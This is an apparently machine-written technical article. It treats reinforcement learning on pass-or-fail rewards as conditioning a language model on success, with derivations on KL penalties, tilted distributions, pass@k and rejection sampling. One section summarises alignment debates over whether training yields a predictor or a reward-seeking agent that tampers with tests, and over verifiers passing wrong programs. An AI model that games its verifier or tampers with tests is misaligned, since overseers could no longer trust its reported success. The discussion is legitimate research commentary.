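# Reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail rewards as conditioning a language model on success

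## Pass-or-fail training and what conditioning means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model writes, for example, a solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code. A program marks the output as passed or failed, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make passing outputs more likely. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces RLVR from Tülu 3 to DeepSeek R1. For Tülu 3, an open model, the research institute Ai2 used RLVR as a small last stage on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's developers ran it at large scale on reasoning problems until the model stopped improving.

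Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty shrinks, the best possible model under this objective approaches the starting model with the failures removed and the passing outputs kept in their original proportions. In probability theory, this operation is called conditioning. Real training runs only approximate the optimum, and many recipes omit the penalty, so how well this description fits a given trained model has to be tested empirically.

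### Outputs, verifiers and success rates

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. It works one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Running the model draws one output from this distribution, and running it again usually draws a different one. An output includes the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so two different routes to the same answer count as two outputs. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a "policy", which is where the letter $\pi$ comes from. Training starts from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People also call it the base model if it has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token of a large body of text.

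A verifier is a function $v(x,y)$ that returns 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. It might compare a final number with an answer key, or run a program against a set of tests. The success rate of the reference model on a prompt is the total probability of everything that passes:

$$s(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, v(x,y).$$

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) adds to this definition the condition that one must first fix the prompting, the sampling method and any hard limits. For example, a tighter cap on output length can turn a pass into a failure without any change to the network.

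### The training step

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights. The policy gradient, on which nearly all of these algorithms rest, is the direction in weight space that raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(v(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In practice, the training algorithm samples some outputs from the model, checks them, and makes those that scored above the baseline $b$ more likely and the others less likely. The baseline is typically an average of recent rewards, and it reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction. The expectation is over the model's own samples, so a solution the model never produces contributes nothing to the estimate, however much reward it would have earned.

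Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each output's score is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight outputs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one passes, it scores about +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero, so the reward provides no signal for that prompt in that round. GRPO also limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. Its standard form includes the penalty for drift, though Lambert reports that many reasoning recipes omit it.

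### KL divergence in two directions

The penalty for drift is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. Take a prompt with two correct answers, A and B, and a target distribution that gives each a probability of one half. Now let a model drift towards A. Reverse KL puts the model in the first slot and the target in the second; forward KL swaps them. (The values use natural logarithms.)

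| Model's probabilities for A and B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

If the model stops producing B entirely, reverse KL is only 0.69, because it averages over the model's own outputs, which no longer include B. Forward KL averages over the target, half of which is B, so it grows without limit as the model's probability of B approaches zero.

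The asymmetry runs the other way for outputs that the target forbids. If the target allows only A and the model keeps 1% of its probability on B, forward KL is only about 0.01, but reverse KL is infinite. Dymetman (2026) concludes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a distribution with no failures cannot serve directly as a reverse-KL target for an ordinary language model, because such a model always leaves a little probability on failing text.

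The usual penalty is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the trained model as the first argument. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given amount of drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### Pass@k

With a pass-or-fail reward, the average reward is the probability that a single output passes. To measure what a model can do in several attempts, evaluators also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs passes, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. For a problem where each output passes with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

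Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators draw $n \ge k$ outputs, count the $c$ that pass, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all $k$-output subsets that contain no pass. With ten outputs, two passes and $k=5$, there are 252 ways to choose five outputs, and 56 of them include neither pass, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$. This estimator is unbiased because every subset of five is itself a fair draw of five outputs. Plugging the observed pass rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 0.67. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average because the function is concave in $p$.

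Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. On a benchmark of two problems, a model with success rates of 0.5 and 0.1 has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@20 of 0.94. If training then raises the first success rate to 1 and lowers the second to 0, pass@1 rises to 0.50 but pass@20 falls to 0.50, because no number of attempts will now solve the second problem.

### Throwing out the failures

A greengrocer opens a crate of 100 pieces of fruit and finds 40 rotten ones, 40 sound apples and 20 sound pears. She throws away the rotten fruit. Of the 60 pieces left, two thirds are apples and one third are pears; there were two apples for every pear among the sound fruit before she started, and there still are. That is all conditioning means. For a language model and a verifier, it gives

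$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, v(x,y)}{s(x)}.$$

Conditioning gives failing outputs probability zero and multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same number, $1/s(x)$. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model. Outputs that were impossible stay impossible, and rare ways of passing stay rare relative to other ways of passing. On the two-problem benchmark above, conditioning would raise both success rates to 1, because the reference model sometimes solves each problem.

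We can sample from the filtered model without any training by drawing responses from the original model and checking each one until one passes. This takes $1/s(x)$ attempts on average, which is 4 when the success rate $s(x)$ is a quarter and 1,000 when it is one in a thousand. Training is meant to do this work once and produce a network that no longer needs a verifier and generalizes to prompts it has not seen.

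The filtered model is only one of many models that maximise a pass-or-fail reward. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that the conditional distribution, which the filtered model samples from, is an optimum of the plain pass-or-fail reward. A model that always repeats one passing answer earns exactly the same reward, as does any mixture of the two. The KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the filtered model.

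### Where the idea came from

The idea of finding good actions by conditioning is older than language models. Levine (2018) set out the general version, known as control as inference, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, crediting earlier work under names such as maximum entropy reinforcement learning and KL-divergence control. An agent moves through a series of states and takes an action in each. For each step, the framework adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal and sets the probability of a yes to $\exp(\text{reward})$, which requires rewards to be zero or negative. It then conditions on every step being optimal and infers which actions were likely. If the environment is deterministic, the resulting probability of each sequence of actions is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward.

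The exponential looks arbitrary, and Levine admits this but defends it on the grounds that it gives a simple posterior. When the environment is random, naive conditioning also confuses good choices with good luck. A rich person is more likely than others to have bought a winning lottery ticket, but that is no reason to buy lottery tickets. An agent trained this way takes wild risks, which Levine fixes with a modified derivation. The problem remains for a language model that acts through tools in an unpredictable environment. It doesn't arise when a model answers a single prompt and the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, because the only randomness is then in the model's own sampling.

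The KL penalty came into language-model tuning for more practical reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The reward came from a second network fitted to human comparisons. Following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, they subtracted $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each output. This term kept the outputs varied and kept the model within the range where the reward network's scores were meaningful. In the style tasks, the human judges rated only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. In one test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues computed the optimal policy exactly and compared their trained policies with it.

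Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained what that optimum is. For any reward $r$ and any $\beta$ above zero, the best distribution is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponential stands in for the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Substituting it into the training objective and rearranging gives, for each prompt,

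$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising penalised reward is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. When a posterior is too complex to represent, they use the nearest distribution from a family they can represent. Here the family is every distribution the network can express under some setting of its weights.

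Korbak and colleagues argued from this that the procedure should not be thought of as reinforcement learning at all. They pointed out that maximising reward without the penalty collapses the model onto its top-scoring outputs, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without maximising reward. They concluded that the procedure works because it matches a target distribution. They acknowledged that their account did not explain why, in earlier experiments, average reward had grown roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offered little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) extended the claim to alignment in general, treating it as conditioning a pretrained prior on evidence about what people prefer,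 with reinforcement learning as one technique among several.

The term "conditioning" applies only loosely to training on a graded reward. If a reward model gives one essay 1.0 and another 0.9, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. No fact determines which of these is the right reading of the evidence. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top-scoring essay. With a pass-or-fail reward, all passing outputs have the same score, so $\beta$ doesn't change their odds against one another and only sets how much probability remains on failures. There is also no need to invent an exponential likelihood, because Levine's yes-or-no variable can be the verifier's verdict, and conditioning on "yes" is then conditioning in the textbook sense. Korbak and colleagues touch on this case with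 the example of a chatbot that must never swear (the indicator in their formula is the wrong way round, but the next sentence makes the meaning clear).

### Two expectations about the trained model

This matters to researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems will do what their developers intend, because it bears on what kind of model training produces. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the view that a pretrained language model is a predictor of text, and that a prompt conditions it to predict what would probably follow if the prompt's text existed. The paper counts reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of imposing a condition. On this view, predicting how a trained model will behave involves asking what kinds of text in the reference distribution would have passed, and who or what the model treats as their author.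 The dangers lie in the prior and in the choice of condition. If passing outputs resemble what a malign AI would write, the conditioned model may be predicting a malign AI.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that one can condition a predictor only on observations. A condition such as "the camera shows a diamond in the vault" also admits worlds in which a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. The same warning applies to verifiers, because a pass shows only that the tests succeeded, and a wrong program can pass its tests. Hubinger and colleagues say they are uncertain whether the predictive view is correct for models after reinforcement learning, especially after training on human feedback.

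The rival view is that enough reinforcement learning produces an agent that pursues reward, doing the task when that is the best way to pass and tampering with the tests when that works better. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this does not happen by default. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and says that training does not generally select for one. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was attending to the rubbish and the bin when the reward arrived, the reward strengthens those habits. Selecting for high reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanied reward in training. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at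 it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the opposing case in the comments on the post. He argued that gradient descent selects for policies that get a lot of reward. In a system that understands its situation well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to get more reward than "try to complete the task", so he usually expects training to favour it over time. He thought the analogy with people was weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for reward. The dispute depends partly on how often reward fails to match success at the task during training, and on whether the model ever tries the actions that would reveal the mismatch.

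Turner's position also differs from the conditioning view. His post covers policy-gradient methods, but he says he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it does in RLVR. His claim is about the mechanisms that updates build inside a network, whereas the conditioning result is only about the probabilities of outputs. A network could match the filtered model on every training prompt either by predicting what a competent author would write or by working out what the verifier will accept, and its outputs on those prompts would not reveal which it was doing.

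## The exact result, worked on a model with five outputs

Dymetman illustrates the theory with a model that has five possible outputs for a single prompt. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The verifier passes the first three and fails the other two, so the success rate $s$ is 0.5. Setting the probabilities of the failures to zero and dividing the rest by 0.5 gives the filtered model, (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

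### Why reward alone leaves a tie

When the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is zero, every model that always passes gets the top score of 1. In the example, these include the filtered model, a model that always produces output 1, and one that gives each of the first three outputs a probability of one third. An algorithm that only increases the average reward could stop at any of them, depending on its starting point and which outputs it happens to sample.

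These models do differ in their distance from the reference model. Suppose a distribution $q$ puts all its probability on passing outputs. On those outputs $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = s\,\pi_*(y)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{s\,\pi_*(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_*) + \log\frac{1}{s}.$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ is the filtered model. The filtered model is therefore closer to the reference than any other distribution that always passes. In the example, the divergence from the reference is 0.69 for the filtered model, 0.75 for the even three-way split, and 2.30 for the model that always produces output 1.

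*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) defines the target of training by these two properties: the model always passes, and it stays as close to the reference as that allows. Ordinary training with a KL penalty aims for this target only indirectly.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

Now restore the penalty. With a single prompt we can drop $x$ from the notation, and the objective is

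$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[v(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The trick is to write the reward as a logarithm, $v = \beta \log e^{v/\beta}$, and move it inside the other one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominators don't sum to one, so they aren't a probability distribution. Call their sum $Z$ and divide each of them by it. The result is the tilted distribution, $\pi^*_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}/Z$, and the objective becomes

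$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta).$$

The KL term is zero only when the model equals the tilted distribution, so that distribution is the single best model, with a score of $\beta \log Z$. This identity comes from Korbak and colleagues and holds for any reward.

A pass-or-fail reward simplifies it a great deal, because the exponential takes only two values, $e^{1/\beta}$ for a pass and 1 for a failure. The passing outputs have total reference probability $s$ and the failing ones $1-s$, which gives

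$$Z = 1 - s + s\,e^{1/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*_\beta(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{1/\beta}/Z & \text{if } y \text{ passes,} \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/Z & \text{if } y \text{ fails.}\end{cases}$$

All passing outputs share one multiplier, and all failing outputs share a smaller one. In the five-output model at $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 1.859, and the multipliers are 1.46 for passing outputs and 0.54 for failing ones.

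| $\beta$ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Success rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 0.653 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |
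| Filtered model | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

### The limit, and the one sense in which it fails

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $e^{1/\beta}$ grows without bound. The multiplier for passing outputs approaches $1/s$ and the multiplier for failures approaches zero, so each output's probability approaches its value under the filtered model.

The tilted distribution also converges to the filtered model under two stronger measures of closeness. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between the tilted distribution and the filtered model equals the tilted distribution's failure rate, which is 0.0067 at $\beta = 0.2$ and vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_* \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta)$, is minus the logarithm of the tilted distribution's success rate, so it vanishes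 too. Dymetman credits the first two results to Kruszewski and colleagues and believes the forward-KL result is new.

The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta \,\|\, \pi_*)$, is infinite at every positive $\beta$ because the tilted distribution gives outputs 4 and 5 some probability and the filtered model gives them none. It is infinite even at $\beta = 0.01$, where the tilted distribution fails only about once in $10^{43}$ attempts, so an infinite reverse KL does not indicate how alike the two models are in use.

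A vanishing penalty can pick a winner where no penalty leaves a tie, because we find the best model at each positive $\beta$ before letting $\beta$ go to zero. At $\beta = 0.01$ the filtered model scores 0.993 and the model that always produces output 1 scores 0.977. At $\beta = 0.001$ the gap is 0.0016. The gap shrinks in proportion to $\beta$ but never changes sign, so the filtered model beats any given rival once $\beta$ is small enough. In a real training run, that shrinking gap has to be detected through the noise of sampled rewards.

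The limit also doesn't determine how the objective ranks models that fall short of the optimum. Dymetman compares two such models. The first is the filtered model with 7% of its probability moved to failures, so it passes 93% of the time but is otherwise unchanged. The second, (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), passes 98% of the time but rarely produces outputs 1 and 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first scores higher, 0.886 against 0.858. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.064, the second scores higher, and at 0.05 it scores 0.919 against 0.908. Ranking the second model higher does no harm if training can reach the tilted distribution, which outscores both, but it can cause collapse in a network that cannot represent that distribution.

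### The success rate and its price

There is a second derivation that makes it easier to see why the odds among passing outputs stay put. Researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), split the KL divergence between two models into three parts. They write the split for forward KL, but the same algebra works for the reverse KL used as a penalty. If the trained model passes with probability $\mu$,

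$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, s) + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \pi^+_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^- \,\|\, \pi^-_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the model's distribution given that it passes, $\pi^-$ is its distribution given that it fails, and the first term compares two biased coins:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, s) = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{s} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-s}.$$

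The reward depends only on $\mu$. Changing the mix within the passing outputs, or within the failing ones, adds to the penalty and earns nothing, so the optimum leaves both mixes alone. All that remains is to choose the $\mu$ that maximises $\mu - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, s)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu = \frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - s + s\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

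In words, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever the odds were before.

The KL divergence this produces is the coin term alone. As $\beta$ shrinks and $\mu$ approaches 1, it rises towards $-\log s$, which is 0.69 for the five-output model, 6.9 for a prompt with a success rate of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. Full conditioning therefore requires a finite KL divergence, which is larger for harder prompts. If the reference model is imperfect, the optimum at any positive $\beta$ has $\mu$ below 1, so its KL divergence is slightly below this limit.

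The Meituan and Nanyang researchers regard that shortfall as a defect. They propose penalising only changes in the mix of passing outputs and dropping the other two parts of the divergence. The best model under this penalty always passes and keeps the reference model's mix of passes, so it is exactly the filtered model for any positive $\beta$, without taking a limit. Like the other results here, this one holds for an idealised model that can produce any output distribution.

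### How small β has to be

The optimum multiplies the odds of passing by a fixed factor, so the same value of $\beta$ has very different effects on different prompts. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. The optimum passes 99.995% of the time on a prompt with $s = 0.5$, about 96% of the time with $s = 0.001$, and about 2% of the time with $s = 0.000001$.

The difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Moving all the way to the filtered model increases the reward by at most 1 and incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/s)$. That penalty is 0.69 for the one-in-a-thousand prompt, which is less than the reward gained, but 1.38 for the one-in-a-million prompt, which is more than the maximum reward. The optimum passes half the time when $\beta$ is roughly $1/\log(1/s)$, and it resembles the filtered model only when $\beta$ is well below that value.

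Dymetman makes the same point by starting with a target success rate and solving for $\beta$. To get a 90% success rate, $\beta$ should be 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, the required $\beta$ is infinite, so the best thing to do is leave the model unchanged. He suggests that researchers state the success rate they want and work out $\beta$ from it, since it is hard to tell from $\beta$ alone what the resulting model should be like.

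Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, found a way to make $\beta$ depend on the prompt. They replaced the ordinary reward with pass@k, so that the model earns 1 if any of $k$ attempts passes, and kept the KL penalty. The optimum is again a tilted distribution, but with an effective coefficient of

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k(1-\mu)^{k-1}},$$

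where $\mu$ is the optimum's own success rate, so one has to solve for it numerically. The penalty becomes strong on easy prompts, where extra passes hardly help once one of eight attempts is likely to succeed, and weak on hard ones. Solving their equation for $\beta = 0.1$ gives the following.

| Reference success rate | Optimum for single attempts | Optimum for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 56% |
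| 0.001 | 96% | 31% |
| 0.000001 | 2% | 23% |

The last column gives each attempt's chance of passing. The formula from Matrenok and colleagues raises the total probability of the same passing outputs and keeps their relative odds the same. It therefore cannot add new reasoning strategies, which they suggest are required for success on very hard prompts.

Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current trained model, which can also effectively lower $\beta$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the exponents add up, so solving the problem $k$ times in succession has the same optimum as solving it once at $\beta/k$. In the five-output model, five rounds at $\beta = 1$ lead to the row for $\beta = 0.2$. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, the equivalence held for the reward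 used in training, but the true reward was considerably higher with resets than with a lower $\beta$. The equal optima cannot explain this difference.

The values people use can be tiny. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, built an algorithm directly on the exact solution. Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution gives

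$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = v(y) - \beta\log Z,$$

so they estimated $\beta\log Z$ for each prompt from eight samples of the reference model, and then fitted the network to this equation by least squares. They used $\beta = 1/2$ for the estimate, to make it smoother, and 0.001 for the fit. (Mixing the two means that in general no distribution satisfies the equation exactly.)

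At $\beta = 0.001$ the odds multiplier is $e^{1000}$. If a prompt's only passing output is 1,000 tokens long, with an average probability of about 0.37 per token, the output's total probability is around $e^{-1000}$, and the reference model will never produce it in practice. The exact optimum would produce it about half the time. No training run will reach that optimum, because the algorithm learns only from outputs it samples. Brantley and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only for prompts whose success rate stays above some positive floor, and their algorithm has an optional step that drops any prompt on which all the reference samples fail. With eight samples, that step would discard a prompt with a 5% success rate about two-thirds of the time.

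If $s$ is exactly zero, then $Z = 1$, every multiplier is 1, and the optimum is the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues treat this as a boundary case, along with $s = 1$, which has the same optimum. The filtered model doesn't exist when $s = 0$, because its formula divides by zero. An ordinary language model gives every token some probability, so $s$ can be exactly zero only because of something outside the model, such as a length limit that cuts off every solution or an answer key in a format that no output can match.

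### What the optimum predicts

The most direct prediction is that training leaves the odds among passing outputs unchanged. In the five-output model, output 2 is 2.2 times as likely as output 1 both before and after training, at every $\beta$. For a real model, the log-probability of every passing output to a given prompt should rise by the same amount. If training makes short passing solutions much more common relative to long passing ones, the trained model is not the optimum. The prediction requires a verifier that always gives the same text the same verdict. If verdicts are random, the reward is in effect graded, and the odds among outputs can shift.

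A trained model can lose variety without deviating from the optimum. In the example, entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, falls from 1.57 in the reference model to 1.05 in the filtered model because two of the five outputs are gone. The informative comparison is between the passing outputs of the trained model and those of the reference model.

For pass@k, the prediction is that it never falls. The multiplier $e^{1/\beta}$ is greater than 1, so $\mu \ge s$ on every prompt, and therefore

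$$1-(1-\mu)^k \;\ge\; 1-(1-s)^k$$

for every $k$. An average over problems preserves the inequality. The two sides get closer as $k$ grows, because the reference model eventually solves everything it can solve. With $s = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, the reference model needs about 3,100 attempts to match the optimum's single-attempt success rate of 96%. So the exact optimum accounts for a large gain at pass@1 that fades at large $k$, but it doesn't account for a trained model that falls below the reference model. If evaluators see that on the training prompts, with the same verifier and sampling settings and enough samples to rule out chance, something has kept training from reaching the optimum. On problems outside the training set the inequality has no force, because it holds for each prompt separately and the derivation does not cover what one network carries over from some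 prompts to others.

The optimum can also appear to have new abilities. Take a problem with $s = 0.000001$ and let $\beta = 0.05$. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples from the reference model has a 0.1% chance of seeing a pass, and will almost certainly record the problem as unsolved. The optimum passes 99.8% of the time. The evaluator would conclude that training had taught the model to solve the problem, although the optimum only makes solutions that the reference model could already produce more likely. To tell the difference, the evaluator would have to estimate how likely the reference model was to produce those solutions, which counting passes in a limited sample cannot do when they are this rare.

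In practice, training directly on that one problem is unlikely to produce such a jump because of the sampling bottleneck. With groups of eight outputs, the first pass would take about 125,000 groups on average, and the reward would give no signal until then. If a real run does solve such a problem, it is more likely because training on easier prompts helped or because the success rate rose in stages.

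### Sampling until something passes

Drawing from the reference model until the verifier accepts is called rejection sampling, and a short sum proves that it gives exactly the filtered model. To finish on a passing output $y$ at attempt $n$, the procedure must fail $n-1$ times and then draw $y$. Summing over all possible $n$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-s)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{s} = \pi_*(y).$$

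For output 2, the sum is $0.22 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.44$. The average number of attempts is $1/s = 2$.

In practice, anyone who runs this procedure on a hard problem will limit it to some number of attempts $n$. Suppose it returns the last failure if none of the $n$ attempts passes. The passing outputs then keep their original proportions relative to each other, as do the failing outputs, and the success rate is the reference model's pass@n. The result is a tilted distribution with a particular $\beta$, so we can interpret $\beta$ as a number of attempts. On very hard prompts, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ behaves like the reference model with about 22,000 attempts and a perfect judge. On a prompt with $s = 0.5$, the equivalent number is about 14.

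Rejection sampling also gives a training method, rejection fine-tuning, which trains the network on the accepted outputs as ordinary text. The usual next-token loss on those outputs equals the forward KL from the filtered model to the network, plus a constant. As Kruszewski and colleagues point out, this method therefore trains the network directly toward the filtered model, with no $\beta$ to choose, provided that all the samples come from the original reference model.

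### Russo's account of imitating success

A person who trains on successful samples doesn't appear to be optimising anything, and it isn't obvious what problem the procedure solves. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, answers this one token at a time. Let $h$ be the text so far. Write $V(h)$ for the chance that the reference model will go on to pass from there, and $Q(h,a)$ for the same chance once it has added the token $a$. Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities of the filtered model:

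$$\pi_*(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}.$$

Suppose outputs 1 and 4 of the five-output model begin with the word "Let" and the others with "We". The reference model starts with "Let" 35% of the time and passes 29% of the time when it does. After "We", it passes 62% of the time. Conditioning on success lowers the probability of "Let" to $0.35 \times 0.286/0.5 = 0.20$ and raises that of "We" to 0.80. To match the filtered model, the network must therefore estimate, at each token, how likely each continuation is to pass.

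Russo proves that, at every point in the text, the relative gain in success from changing the next token alone equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old next-token distributions, $\sum_a (\pi_*-\pi_{\text{ref}})^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both equal the variance of $Q$ across tokens divided by the square of its mean, which he calls action-influence. For the choice between "Let" and "We", all three quantities are 0.099, and changing that word alone raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.549. The rest of the gain comes from changing the later tokens.

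From this he shows that conditioning on success is the exact solution to a trust-region problem, in which the goal is to maximize estimated improvement while limiting how far the policy moves. The movement is measured by chi-squared divergence, and the variation in the reference model's success rates determines the limit. Better-known trust-region methods use KL divergence and let the user set the limit. He also proves that exact conditioning never lowers the chance of success, either at the start of an output or at any point within it.

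Russo calls the method conservative and illustrates this weakness with a choice between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who picks at random and then conditions on having won will choose the better machine 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing it. This weakness arises because chance still affects the outcome after the choice. For a language model with a consistent verifier, the full text determines the verdict, so one round of exact conditioning raises the success rate to 1. How conservative the method is also depends on the data, which determine how much divergence is permitted. If we treat the whole output as a single choice, the permitted divergence is $(1-s)/s$, which is 1 in the five-output model and about a million when $s$ is one in a million.

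His paper also connects rejection fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. At the starting weights, the training step on successful samples is the plain policy gradient multiplied by $1/s$, so both point in the same direction. After that first step, rejection fine-tuning keeps moving towards the conditioned version of a frozen model, whereas the policy gradient method draws new samples from the changed model and computes a new direction from them.

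Russo's results are exact but assume exact conditioning, and he mostly leaves aside finite data and the limits of real networks. The one exception is a bound on how far an imperfect copy's success rate can fall. For text generation, if the network's average loss on successful outputs exceeds the best possible by $\Delta$, its success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the filtered model's, which is 100%. An excess of 0.02 guarantees a success rate of at least 90%. But $\Delta$ is summed over the whole output, so for a 1,000-token solution the same guarantee requires an average excess of at most 0.00002 per token.

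## A three-token model that collapses onto one answer
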